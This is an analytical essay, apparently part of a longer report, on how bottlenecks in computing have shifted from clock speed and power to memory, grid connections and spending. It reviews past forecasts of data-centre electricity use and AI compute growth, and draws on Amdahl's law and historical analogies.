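In May 2004 Intel cancelled its planned successor to the Pentium 4 and turned to chips with two cores, each a complete processor. A core that runs 20% slower can also run at about 20% lower voltage, so it uses 51% of the power (0.8³). Two such cores use about as much power as one at full speed and can do up to 1.6 times as much work. The gain is smaller if part of the program has to run in sequence, a limit known as Amdahl's law.

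Older programs gained little from a second core. In 2011 the National Research Council found that programmers could keep two or four cores busy with separate tasks but had no general method for splitting a single task across cores. It also warned that power would limit parallel computers within a decade.

Shrinking transistors by a factor of 1.4 fits twice as many into the same area, each with 0.71 times the capacitance. If voltage and clock speed stay fixed, then by the formula, power per unit of area rises by a factor of 1.4. A chip with the same power limit could run only 71% of its transistors at once, or 51% after another generation. Engineers call the unpowered part dark silicon. If every transistor ran at once, the chip would first make errors and might then fuse, according to Big Think's *The Great Technology Slow Down*.

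*Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (2011), by Hadi Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues, made a more detailed forecast using models of transistors, cores and parallel programs. It predicted that 21% of a chip would have to stay off in the 22-nanometre generation, then about a year away, and more than half at 8 nanometres. It also predicted that parallel programs would run at most about 8 times as fast by 2024, compared with 32 times if performance had doubled in each of five generations. The study covered general-purpose cores, so its limits did not necessarily apply to chips that did a narrower range of work with less energy.

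### Graphics processors and neural networks

Graphics processors (GPUs) already had hundreds of simple arithmetic units instead of a few complex cores, because drawing an image requires performing the same arithmetic on millions of points.

Neural networks suit this design because most of their work is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers gives a million results, each the sum of 1,000 products, and no result depends on another. One arithmetic unit doing 3 billion multiply-and-add steps a second would take a third of a second. A GPU with 512 units at half that speed could finish in about 1.3 milliseconds. By 2012 a good ordinary processor also had several units, so the GPU's advantage in practice was usually closer to tenfold. The memory wall is also much less of a limit for matrix multiplication, since the chip can use each number 1,000 times after fetching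 it.

AlexNet made this advantage widely known in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained the network, which had 60 million parameters, on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards made for video games. In that year's ImageNet image-recognition contest, the correct label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Other researchers had already trained networks on GPUs, but this margin persuaded much of the field to follow. Memory was again a limit. The network was too large for one card's 3 GB, so the team had to split it across two.

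Moravec's estimate had left open which operations to apply to an image, and AlexNet learned these from examples. New Savanna (2026) quotes a computer-vision researcher who saw a similar result in 2021, when a simple system trained with far more computing beat hand-designed methods. The researcher traces the idea to Moravec's 1976 essay.

Engineers relaxed some of these limits, which helped every program, and bypassed others, which helped only programs that suited the new method.

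| Limit | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits that drew power while idle | CMOS | Relaxed |
| Heat from denser chips, until about 2004 | Lower voltage | Relaxed |
| Slow main memory | Caches | Bypassed where programs reuse data |
| Clock speed, since about 2004 | Many cores and GPUs | Bypassed where the work can run in parallel |

The limit on clock speed still applies to AI chips. An H100 runs at just under 2 GHz, about half the clock speed of the fastest Pentium 4 in 2004, and gets its performance from thousands of arithmetic units working in parallel. Adding more units does not help when each calculation has to wait for the one before. The latency wall described earlier is the same problem in training runs.

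## How have earlier forecasts of a limit on computing turned out?

Forecasters have been wrong in both directions. Several well-known forecasts made between 1999 and 2015 greatly overestimated computing's future electricity use. Later forecasters expected demand to stay flat and missed the growth of AI. Papers on AI computing from 2018 to 2022 included a growth trend that stopped holding almost immediately and premature warnings about cost and data.

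### The coal behind the internet

In a May 1999 *Forbes* article, "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", Peter Huber and Mark Mills estimated that the internet used 290 TWh a year, or 8% of US electricity, and that all digital equipment used 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the grid's power within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces the article and the argument that followed.

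They multiplied rough counts of devices by the power each one drew. They assumed that a typical PC with its peripherals drew 1,000 watts and used about 1,000 kWh a year for someone online 12 hours a week. Those hours would use only 624 kWh, though they believed office use was higher. In a letter to the magazine, researchers from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and others put a PC and monitor at about 150 watts. An office PC, monitor and printer drew about 60 watts averaged over a year, or 526 kWh, which is about half the 1,000 kWh assumed. The researchers also wrote that the article had counted twice as many office PCs as existed. Together, the two errors would inflate the estimate of electricity used by office PCs about fourfold.

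Mills repeated his figures to Congress in February 2000, and Koomey (2000) answered him point by point in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*. Koomey and his Berkeley colleagues had replaced Mills's assumptions with measured data, which cut the estimate for the internet by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1% of US electricity. They estimated that all office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3%, including the power used to manufacture it. Growth in US electricity sales also slowed as internet use took off, from 2.6% a year between 1985 and 1995 to 2.1% a year afterwards, which was further evidence against Mills's figures.

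Both men had sponsors with an interest in the answer. Mills advised the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal group. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which promoted efficient computers, paid for Koomey's rebuttal. But anyone with a power meter could check how much power a PC used.

A 2026 presentation by NASEO, an association of US state energy officials, compares the forecast with an estimate that data centres used about 2% of US electricity by 2010. Adding PCs and other devices would still leave the total far below half. IEEE Spectrum's *Fueling the Internet* gives a later version of the forecast, 30 to 50% in 20 years, which also proved much too high.

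Huber and Mills knew chips were improving. They cited an industry roadmap in which, over about ten years, the number of transistors on a chip would grow 67-fold and its clock speed 4.5-fold, while its power use doubled. That is roughly 150 times as much switching per watt. If all digital equipment had improved at that rate, computing would have had to grow about 800-fold in a decade to use half the grid's electricity.

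### Why the doubling stopped

EPA (2007), a report to Congress, used a more careful method. Its study team, led by Berkeley researchers, added up the energy use of all the equipment in service, as the IEA does today. They found that data centres had used 61 TWh in 2006, more than twice as much as in 2000, and projected that use would exceed 100 TWh in 2011 if current efficiency trends continued. A fact sheet from the U.S. Department of Energy implies a figure of about 107 TWh.

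Actual use in 2011 was about 68 TWh, judging by 2016 estimates from Smith and colleagues at Berkeley. A later revision would lower that to about 60 TWh, so the projection was 57 to 78% too high. Actual use fell between two other EPA scenarios, one in which operators ran their equipment better (about 84 TWh) and one in which they adopted the best practices of the time (about 47 TWh).

Growth slowed mainly because companies bought fewer additional servers. Shipments rose by 15% a year from 2000 to 2005, 5% a year from 2005 to 2010 and 3% a year after that. Reasons included the 2009 recession and virtualisation, which lets one server do the work of several. Companies also moved work from server rooms, with a typical PUE of 2.5, to very large data centres with a PUE of about 1.2. Smith and colleagues calculated that data centres would have used 60% more electricity in 2014 if server use, cooling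 and other operating practices had stayed at 2010 levels.

Andrae and Edler, two researchers at Huawei in Sweden, made a much larger forecast in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (2015). In their worst case, phones, computers, networks and data centres would together use 51% of the world's electricity in 2030. Data centres alone would use about 3 to 13%, depending on the scenario. The worst case assumed that networks and data centres could not become efficient enough to offset their growth.

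The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) classifies this study as an extrapolation, a method that applies growth rates for demand and efficiency to a known total. Small errors in those rates compound. If traffic grows 30% a year and the energy needed per unit of data falls 20% a year, electricity use rises by half in ten years. If the energy per unit falls by only 10% a year, electricity use rises nearly fivefold.

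Traffic is also a poor guide to a network's electricity use. Mytton explains in *How much energy do data centers use?* that a network device's power depends on the number and speed of its ports, so sending more data through the same port adds little. Ericsson's *Global electricity usage of ICT network operators* found that traffic had grown far faster than the networks' electricity use, which was 242 TWh in 2015, about 1% of the world total. Ericsson sells network equipment, but the study used data from operators in thirty countries.

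*Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey, 2020) summarises a bottom-up estimate of electricity use by the world's data centres, which Eric Masanet, Koomey and colleagues published in *Science* in February 2020. Electricity use rose only 6% between 2010 and 2018, from 194 to 205 TWh, while the number of compute instances (virtual computers running on physical servers) rose 6.5-fold. Energy use per instance therefore fell by about 20% a year. Better cooling contributed, but the larger gains came from more efficient servers and from running about five times as many workloads on each one.

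### Why demand did not stay flat

In 2016 Smith and colleagues projected that US data centres would use 73 TWh in 2020, only 4% more than in 2014, even with server shipments growing 3% a year. According to Shehabi and colleagues, use had already reached 76 TWh in 2018 and rose to 176 TWh in 2023. If it grew steadily between those years, at about 18% a year, it was a little over 100 TWh in 2020. Use would then have reached the level the EPA had expected for 2011 about nine years late.

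The Berkeley team attributes its forecasting error to AI, which none of the 2016 scenarios included. Servers with GPUs became numerous enough to affect the national total in 2017. Ordinary servers also contributed to the growth. According to Smith and colleagues' 2026 update, the United States had 30.9 million servers by 2024, nearly twice as many as in 2018. Only 4.2 million of those in 2024 had AI accelerators.

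The change had therefore begun before Masanet and colleagues published their *Science* paper. The later US estimates show an increase of about 16 TWh between 2016 and 2018, more than the 11 TWh that the paper estimated for the whole world over eight years. Either use fell elsewhere or the global estimate was too low.

Masanet and colleagues said that known efficiency measures could offset the next doubling of computing demand after 2018, if companies and governments kept pursuing them. Compute instances had been doubling about every three years, so the next doubling would have taken only until about 2021. Tasoff (2020), in *The World's Data Plan*, reports that the researchers warned against complacency. Readers who took the paper as evidence that electricity use would stay flat for another decade went beyond its claims.

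Some of the earlier savings also could not be repeated. Lowering a site's PUE from 1.9 to 1.2 cuts its electricity use by 37% for the same computing, but going from 1.2 to the ideal of 1.0 saves only another 17%. In *New perspectives on internet electricity use in 2030*, Andrae criticised other researchers for overestimating future savings and assuming that Moore's law would continue forever. His criticism was reasonable, although he was concerned about data traffic and much of the new demand came from AI. Current forecasts are that data centres will use roughly 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, near the bottom of the range he and Edler gave in 2015.

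### OpenAI's trend and its critics

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported in *AI and Compute* that the computing used in the largest known training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing about 11.5-fold a year. They expected cost to limit this trend eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the growth would end soon.

Their trend ended at AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The table extends it from there and compares it with later models.

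| Model | Date | Actual FLOP | FLOP on the 2018 trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁸ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10³¹ |

By 2020 the trend was about 300 times too high, and by 2025 it was more than 50,000 times too high. AlphaGo Zero was an unusually large run for its date, which makes the later slowdown look sharper. But growth before 2018 also came partly from developers moving from a few graphics cards to large clusters, which they could do only once. After that, each increase required much more money. The computing used still grew about fourfold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

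In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Neil Thompson of MIT and three colleagues concluded that progress along the same lines was becoming economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable, and that further progress would require much more efficient methods. They collected results from more than 1,000 papers on tasks such as image recognition and translation, and measured how much computing each improvement had taken. In image recognition, computing had grown with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error rate took more than 500 times as much computing. They estimated that reducing errors on the ImageNet test to 5% would cost around $100 billion.

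Image recognition is now only a weak test of that forecast. The best systems had cut their error rate on ImageNet to about 9% by 2022 and improved little afterwards, but researchers found that roughly 6% of the labels used to score them were wrong. An error rate of 5% would therefore have been hard to reach or interpret, however much was spent.

The broader argument was half right. Training costs rose steeply, to about $490 million for Grok 4, and developers did find more efficient methods. Ho and colleagues found that the computing needed for language models halves every eight months, which amounts to a 512-fold reduction over six years. Under the ninth-power rule, that reduction alone would be enough to halve the error rate once, although a rate measured on language models may not apply to images. But developers got this far without abandoning deep learning, and companies found far more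 money than academic researchers had ever had.

In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calculated in their own *AI and Compute* that if OpenAI's trend continued, within about five years a single training run would cost as much as the US economy produces in a year. They also examined the supply of chips and the difficulty of making so many work together. They expected growth in computing to slow, and advised policymakers to put more emphasis on talent and better algorithms.

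Lohn and Musser were right about the trend, which the GPT-3 figure shows had already broken. Cost has slowed growth, as they argued, but has not yet stopped it. Growth fell from 11.5-fold a year to fourfold a year, which still made the largest runs about 1,600 times larger between 2020 and 2025. Lohn and Musser wrote ten months before ChatGPT was released and could hardly have counted on the revenue that now helps OpenAI and Anthropic pay for computing.

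In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI compared the growth of training datasets with the stock of text. They predicted that developers would use up high-quality text, such as books, news and scientific papers, before 2026. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web pages worked about as well for training, and that repeating the same text several times was nearly as good as using new text.

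In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues raised their estimate of the usable stock of text to about 300 trillion tokens and moved the date when it would run out to between 2026 and 2032. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models in 2025 on 36 trillion tokens, equal to about an eighth of that stock, though some of the tokens were AI-generated. Training has continued past the original date, but it is too early to judge the new one. The leading developers no longer disclose how much text they use, so outsiders may not notice when a shortage begins.

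### Errors that recur

**Extrapolating demand without allowing for enough efficiency gains** produced the largest overestimates. Huber and Mills extrapolated the number of devices, and Andrae and Edler extrapolated data traffic. EPA did the same to a lesser degree by assuming that operators would run their servers much as before. Thompson and colleagues did something similar with the computing needed for each improvement, but said that better methods could change the result. In every case, higher costs gave people a reason to economise.

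**Extrapolating efficiency gains without allowing for new demand** led to the opposite error. The 2016 Berkeley scenarios varied how well operators would run servers, but none included a new use that needed different hardware. Such a use was hard to predict from equipment sales because accelerators were still a small part of the market in 2016.

**Treating suppliers' present plans as fixed** makes forecasts look more certain than they are. EPA chose a five-year horizon because shipment forecasts went no further, and the 2016 study relied on similar forecasts. These can change substantially within a year or two. Smith and colleagues found that analysts had cut their forecasts of accelerator shipments in 2030 by as much as half, while raising revenue forecasts because each chip had become more powerful and expensive. Orders give reliable information only six months to two years ahead. Epoch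 AI's 2024 forecast underestimated how quickly data centres would get power.

### How much nine forecasts can show

These nine forecasts are a small sample and are not independent. Koomey wrote or co-wrote the 2000 rebuttal, the 2016 projection, the 2020 paper and the 2024 report, so overlapping teams made some of the forecasts and the estimates used to judge them. Lohn and Musser took their starting point from OpenAI's trend. Some forecasts, including EPA's projection and the 51% worst case, were conditional scenarios, and their authors did not claim that the conditions would hold. EPA's warning may have encouraged the savings that made its projection wrong.

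The outcomes these forecasts are judged against are also estimates. Shehabi and colleagues lowered their estimate of US data centres' 2014 electricity use from 70 to about 60 TWh, partly because new data showed fewer servers and partly because they had overestimated the power of the largest ones. An error of that size is too small to explain why the 1999 forecast was wrong, but it is a large part of the apparent error in EPA's forecast.

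The sample is also biased towards famous mistakes. People still quote the *Forbes* article because it was so wrong, and NASEO used it to illustrate poor forecasting. But some forecasts of limits have held up. In 2011 the National Research Council expected clock speeds to double at most in the decade after 2004, and the fastest desktop processors now run at about 6 GHz, less than twice the Pentium 4's 3.8 GHz. A fair count would need a list of forecasts drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out.

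## What does the record of shifting bottlenecks predict, and what does it not?

When engineers speed up one part of a system, the parts they left alone take up a larger share of the running time. This is the main reason the scarce input in computing has kept changing. It is also a good reason to expect today's shortages to move, but developers can't predict from it when that will happen or how much growth they will lose in the meantime.

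### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, and engineers make 90 minutes of it run ten times as fast. Those 90 minutes shrink to 9, while the other 10 stay as they were. The whole job now takes 19 minutes, so it runs 5.3 times as fast, and the untouched tenth takes up 53% of the time. If p is the share of the work that gets faster and N is how many times faster it gets, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ N)

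The formula is called Amdahl's law after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM. Amdahl (1967) argued from measurements and gave no equation. About 40% of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping, such as managing data, and that share had hardly changed in ten years. He thought a specialised machine might halve the housekeeping but could hardly cut it to a third. Since most housekeeping had to run in sequence, adding processors could make a computer at most five to seven times as fast.

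The law also indicates what to work on next. In the example, halving the time spent on the untouched part would have saved 5% of the original job's time, but after the speedup it saves 26% of the time that remains. AI chips have followed a similar course. A Federal Reserve note (2026) describes a steep fall in the cost of GPUs per unit of performance and names high-bandwidth memory as an input that now limits supply.

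### Inputs that cannot replace each other

Economists apply the same idea to production. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a constant-elasticity formula to study how far automation can raise growth. For two equally weighted inputs, such as chips and power, it becomes:

output = (½ × chips^r + ½ × power^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is zero, the inputs must be used in a fixed proportion, as with the earlier accelerators that stayed off for lack of power. The table starts with one unit of each input and adds only chips.

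| Chips | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

With the lower elasticity, adding chips can at most double output. Amdahl's law is this formula with σ = 0.5 and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.5 each.

The elasticity also affects what buyers will pay for. With ten units of chips and σ = 0.5, 1% more power raises output by 0.91%, while 1% more chips raises it by only 0.09%. With σ = 2, the same increase in power raises output by 0.24% and the same increase in chips raises it by 0.76%, so a developer could keep buying chips and largely ignore the power shortage.

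Nobody knows the value of σ for AI. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated it for computing and researchers' labour at AI companies. The two were strong substitutes in one model, but σ was close to zero in another that allowed for experiments growing along with frontier models. The data were too limited to show which model is right. A low value seems plausible for computing and the rest of the economy. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, points out that desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times as productive.

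### How shortages direct invention

The formula explains why companies spend more on a scarce input, but not how anyone finds a way around the shortage. Drawing on the history of industry, Rosenberg (1969) argued in *The Direction of Technological Change* that an obvious imbalance between the parts of a machine can explain why firms tackle one problem before another, because it prevents the owner from getting the full benefit of an earlier improvement. He observed that the desire to lower costs cannot explain this order, since firms always have it.

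Rosenberg's examples include a new steel alloy for cutting tools, shown in Paris in 1900. Tools made from it could cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, up from 18 to 22, but existing lathes could not withstand the strain. Over the next decade, manufacturers redesigned the lathes' frames, gears and drives. The redesign did more than solve the original problem, since the new lathes could also do work that the old ones could not.

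A sudden loss of supply can have the same effect. When Britain's blockade in the First World War cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates, German chemists perfected a way to make nitrogen compounds from the air. Whoever developed a substitute already knew that customers wanted it. Memory manufacturers today are less certain of demand, because their forecasts may count the same orders several times.

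Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, called the lagging part of a system a reverse salient, a military term for a stretch of front line that has fallen behind. His main example in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) is the ship's compass. Iron hulls and electric motors improved ships but disturbed their magnetic compasses, and as guns gained range, a small error in direction caused a larger miss. Elmer Sperry and other inventors worked on the problem, and by the eve of the First World War several had introduced gyrocompasses, which are unaffected by magnetic fields.

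According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), inventors working separately on the same problem in electric power often solved it at the same time, so removing a bottleneck did not depend on one person's idea. But an invention was not always enough. Sperry often had to set up a business to make his inventions, because few established manufacturers would abandon products they had invested in. An organisation, such as a grid operator with a slow queue, can likewise delay a data-centre project.

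### The case for expecting relief

These accounts support a strong argument against treating any particular bottleneck as the end of growth. A shortage raises the price of an input, which pays for new factories and for research into using less of it. It also leads many engineers to work on the same problem, and they have solved such problems so often that it is reasonable to expect a solution even when nobody can yet describe it.

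Amdahl made this argument in 1967. He admitted that it was hard to foresee how engineers would overcome the bottlenecks of a single processor, but noted that "successive obstacles have been hurdled". Single processors kept getting much faster for about 37 years, until heat stopped clock speeds from rising. After that, most growth came from the parallel machines he had argued against.

The oil shocks of the 1970s are a better-measured case. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, studied US data from 1949 onwards and found that the economy could hardly replace fossil energy with capital or labour in the short run. Assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.02, they calculated that improving technology raised the output each unit of energy could support by 0.1% a year up to 1973 and by 2.54% a year afterwards. In their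 model, energy's share of national income settles at about 7% because research can shift towards saving energy. Without that shift, the share would eventually reach 100%.

Some of the apparent saving may have come from a shift towards services, which need less energy, although manufacturing alone showed a similar but weaker change. The relief was also slow, since energy efficiency growing at 2.54% a year takes 28 years to double. It involved a trade-off too, because progress in saving capital and labour slowed while energy-saving technology advanced.

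### Where the argument is weak

Earlier bottlenecks lasted for very different lengths of time. TSMC's expansion eased the shortage of advanced packaging in about a year, while clock speeds have less than doubled since 2004. Three years without growth looks short in a history of computing, but it would leave a developer with one twenty-seventh of the training compute it had planned if that compute would otherwise have tripled each year.

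High prices also ease a shortage only if new suppliers can enter the market. Payments to power plants in PJM rose nearly sevenfold in a year, but new plants still had to wait in the queue to connect to the grid.

In some cases, the limit stayed and people changed what they were trying to do. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported tests at Sandia National Laboratories on a computer with 1,024 processors. In three engineering programs, 0.4 to 0.8% of the work had to run in sequence, which by Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to between about 110 and 200 times. Sandia's engineers achieved speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 times by running larger problems. The sequential part stayed about the same size while the parallel part grew with the number of processors.

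This was useful to scientists who wanted more detailed simulations, but not to anyone who needed the original problem solved a thousand times faster. AI developers can similarly use more chips to process more data at each training step, until the latency wall described earlier makes this unhelpful.

Jones and Tonetti find a similar pattern across the whole US private business sector. They estimate that 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks. The figure is preliminary and relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks firms automated and when. If it is roughly right, productivity grew mainly because machines took over work from human labour, the slowest-improving input, and much less because machines got better at tasks they already did.

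Selection bias is a more basic problem. Computing is an obvious source of lessons about AI because it kept growing, so the bottlenecks in its history are mostly ones that engineers overcame or avoided. Rosenberg warned that "historical examples by themselves prove nothing", and he included one failure. Sixteenth-century armourers tried to keep up with firearms by making armour heavier. The problem was obvious, and skilled people worked on it for generations without success. A suit made for the Duke of Guise in 1588 weighed over 100 pounds without its leg pieces, and by the middle of the next century foot soldiers commonly wore nothing stronger than a leather jerkin.

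### Can power become cheap the way memory did?

Core memory cost about $2 a bit in 1954. At TrendForce's forecast for 2027, a billion bits of the latest high-bandwidth memory will cost $3 to $5.50, even in a shortage. Memory will then be 360 to 670 million times cheaper, before adjusting for inflation. Ways of generating electricity have had very different records:

| Technology | Long-term change in cost |
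|---|---|
| Computer memory, 1954 to 2027 | At least 360 million times cheaper |
| Solar panels, since 1956 | More than 1,900 times cheaper |
| Geothermal electricity | About 5% cheaper a year |
| Nuclear electricity | Two to three times more expensive |

The nuclear figure and the 1956 price for solar come from *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). Solar capacity then cost $256 per watt, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and panels now sell for well under a dollar per watt. The geothermal rate comes from *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017).

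Memory and processors became cheaper mainly through miniaturisation. A bit is just as useful when it is smaller, so manufacturers could keep fitting more on each wafer. But delivering a gigawatt through a transmission line takes thick conductors or high voltages, and a large transformer needs tonnes of steel and copper. Gas turbines also have little room for efficiency gains. The best gas plants already convert more than 60% of their fuel's energy into electricity, so a perfect plant would produce less than 1.7 times as much from the same gas.

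Solar panels and batteries are a partial exception, because factories make them in huge numbers and can improve the design with each generation. Under a generalised form of Moore's law, the cost of such products falls by a steady percentage each year, whereas under Wright's law it falls by a steady percentage each time total production to date doubles. If each doubling made panels 20% cheaper, ten doublings would cut their price by 89%.

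The difference matters for the argument from history because a rush of orders from data centres would bring the next price cut forward if Wright's law is right, but would only lengthen the queue if costs simply fall with time. Past data can hardly settle the question, because the two rules give the same forecast when production grows exponentially. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026), which forecasts solar and wind costs, explains that production has grown roughly exponentially in every data set researchers have studied.

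*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) cautions that neither rule is reliable when a technology changes substantially. Factory-built reactors could therefore avoid the rising costs that nuclear power has had so far, but that record gives no reason to expect that they will.

AI can keep growing without much cheaper power, though, because electricity is only about 5 to 8% of the cost of an AI data centre. Developers mainly need more of it, and sooner. Miniaturisation helps indirectly by raising the amount of computing per watt. Power resembles the earlier inputs in that engineers can learn to use it more efficiently much faster than suppliers can expand it.

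### A larger industry has less room to grow

Most earlier bottlenecks in computing arose when the industry was small compared with the economy. In the first quarter of 2026, computing infrastructure was about 1.5% of US GDP, up from an average of 0.7% between 2015 and 2022 (Juniewicz, 2026, *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*). AI accounted for about 0.8% of GDP. The 1.4% given earlier, from an Epoch AI summary, also covers all computing infrastructure. Counting AI alone, three more years of 70% annual growth would bring its share to about 3.4% of GDP, not 6%.

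The spending behind this cannot keep growing as it has. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft invested $31 billion a decade ago and planned to invest about $650 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). Another 21-fold increase would bring their yearly spending to $13.6 trillion, over 40% of the present US economy.

A small industry can also get the inputs it needs by outbidding other buyers. AI companies can no longer do this for high-bandwidth memory. The more of an input they use, the more their growth depends on how fast its total supply can grow.

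### When growth stops for other reasons

Airliners roughly tripled in speed between the mid-1930s and the late 1950s. Air travel kept growing after that, but most airliners still flew at about the same speed. A further increase had seemed natural, and metal, fuel and engineers were available. Concorde, built by Britain and France, carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a large subsonic jet, and in 1973 the United States had banned civil supersonic flights over land because of their noise. Only British Airways and Air France bought it.

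The spread of electricity in Victorian England also stopped for many years because nervous town councils blocked it, according to Hughes's research, described in American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve* (2026). Britain did eventually electrify, whereas the speed of passenger flight has stayed level for over half a century.

AI growth could stall if customers were unwilling to pay for larger models, or if governments would not let companies build or train them. More turbines or memory would not restart growth in either case. Texas halted approvals for data centres that had money and equipment, and analysts expect the largest cloud companies' spending to level off after 2027.

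### Predictions that could fail

The pattern suggests that memory should become easier to get before grid connections do in the most crowded regions, because manufacturers can copy a production line once it works, while each transmission line needs its own route and permits. Buyers should also economise most on whatever is scarcest, as Nvidia may do by using fewer layers of memory in each stack.

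| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Memory's share of AI chip component costs falls from 63% by 2032, as another component becomes scarce | The share stays above 60% even though new factories have opened |
| Memory eases before grid connections | Waits for power in Virginia fall below two years while memory is still sold out |
| Computing per watt keeps improving by at least 1.4 times a year while power is scarce | The gain slows although power remains hard to get |
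| Solar and batteries supply a growing share of on-site power | Developers keep choosing gas even where sunny land is available and turbines take five years |

The dates and thresholds are judgements, since past bottlenecks lasted anywhere from one year to more than twenty.

The next shortage may also involve none of these inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data and computing for experiments among the things that could hold up AI research. If AI agents took over most programming, for example, companies might wait longest for researchers to decide which experiments to run.

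Prices could fall because suppliers had caught up or because customers wanted less computing. New supply would be the likely reason if memory became cheaper while chip rents and orders for accelerators kept rising. Weaker demand would be more likely if memory, chip rents and turbine prices all fell together and new factories stood idle.
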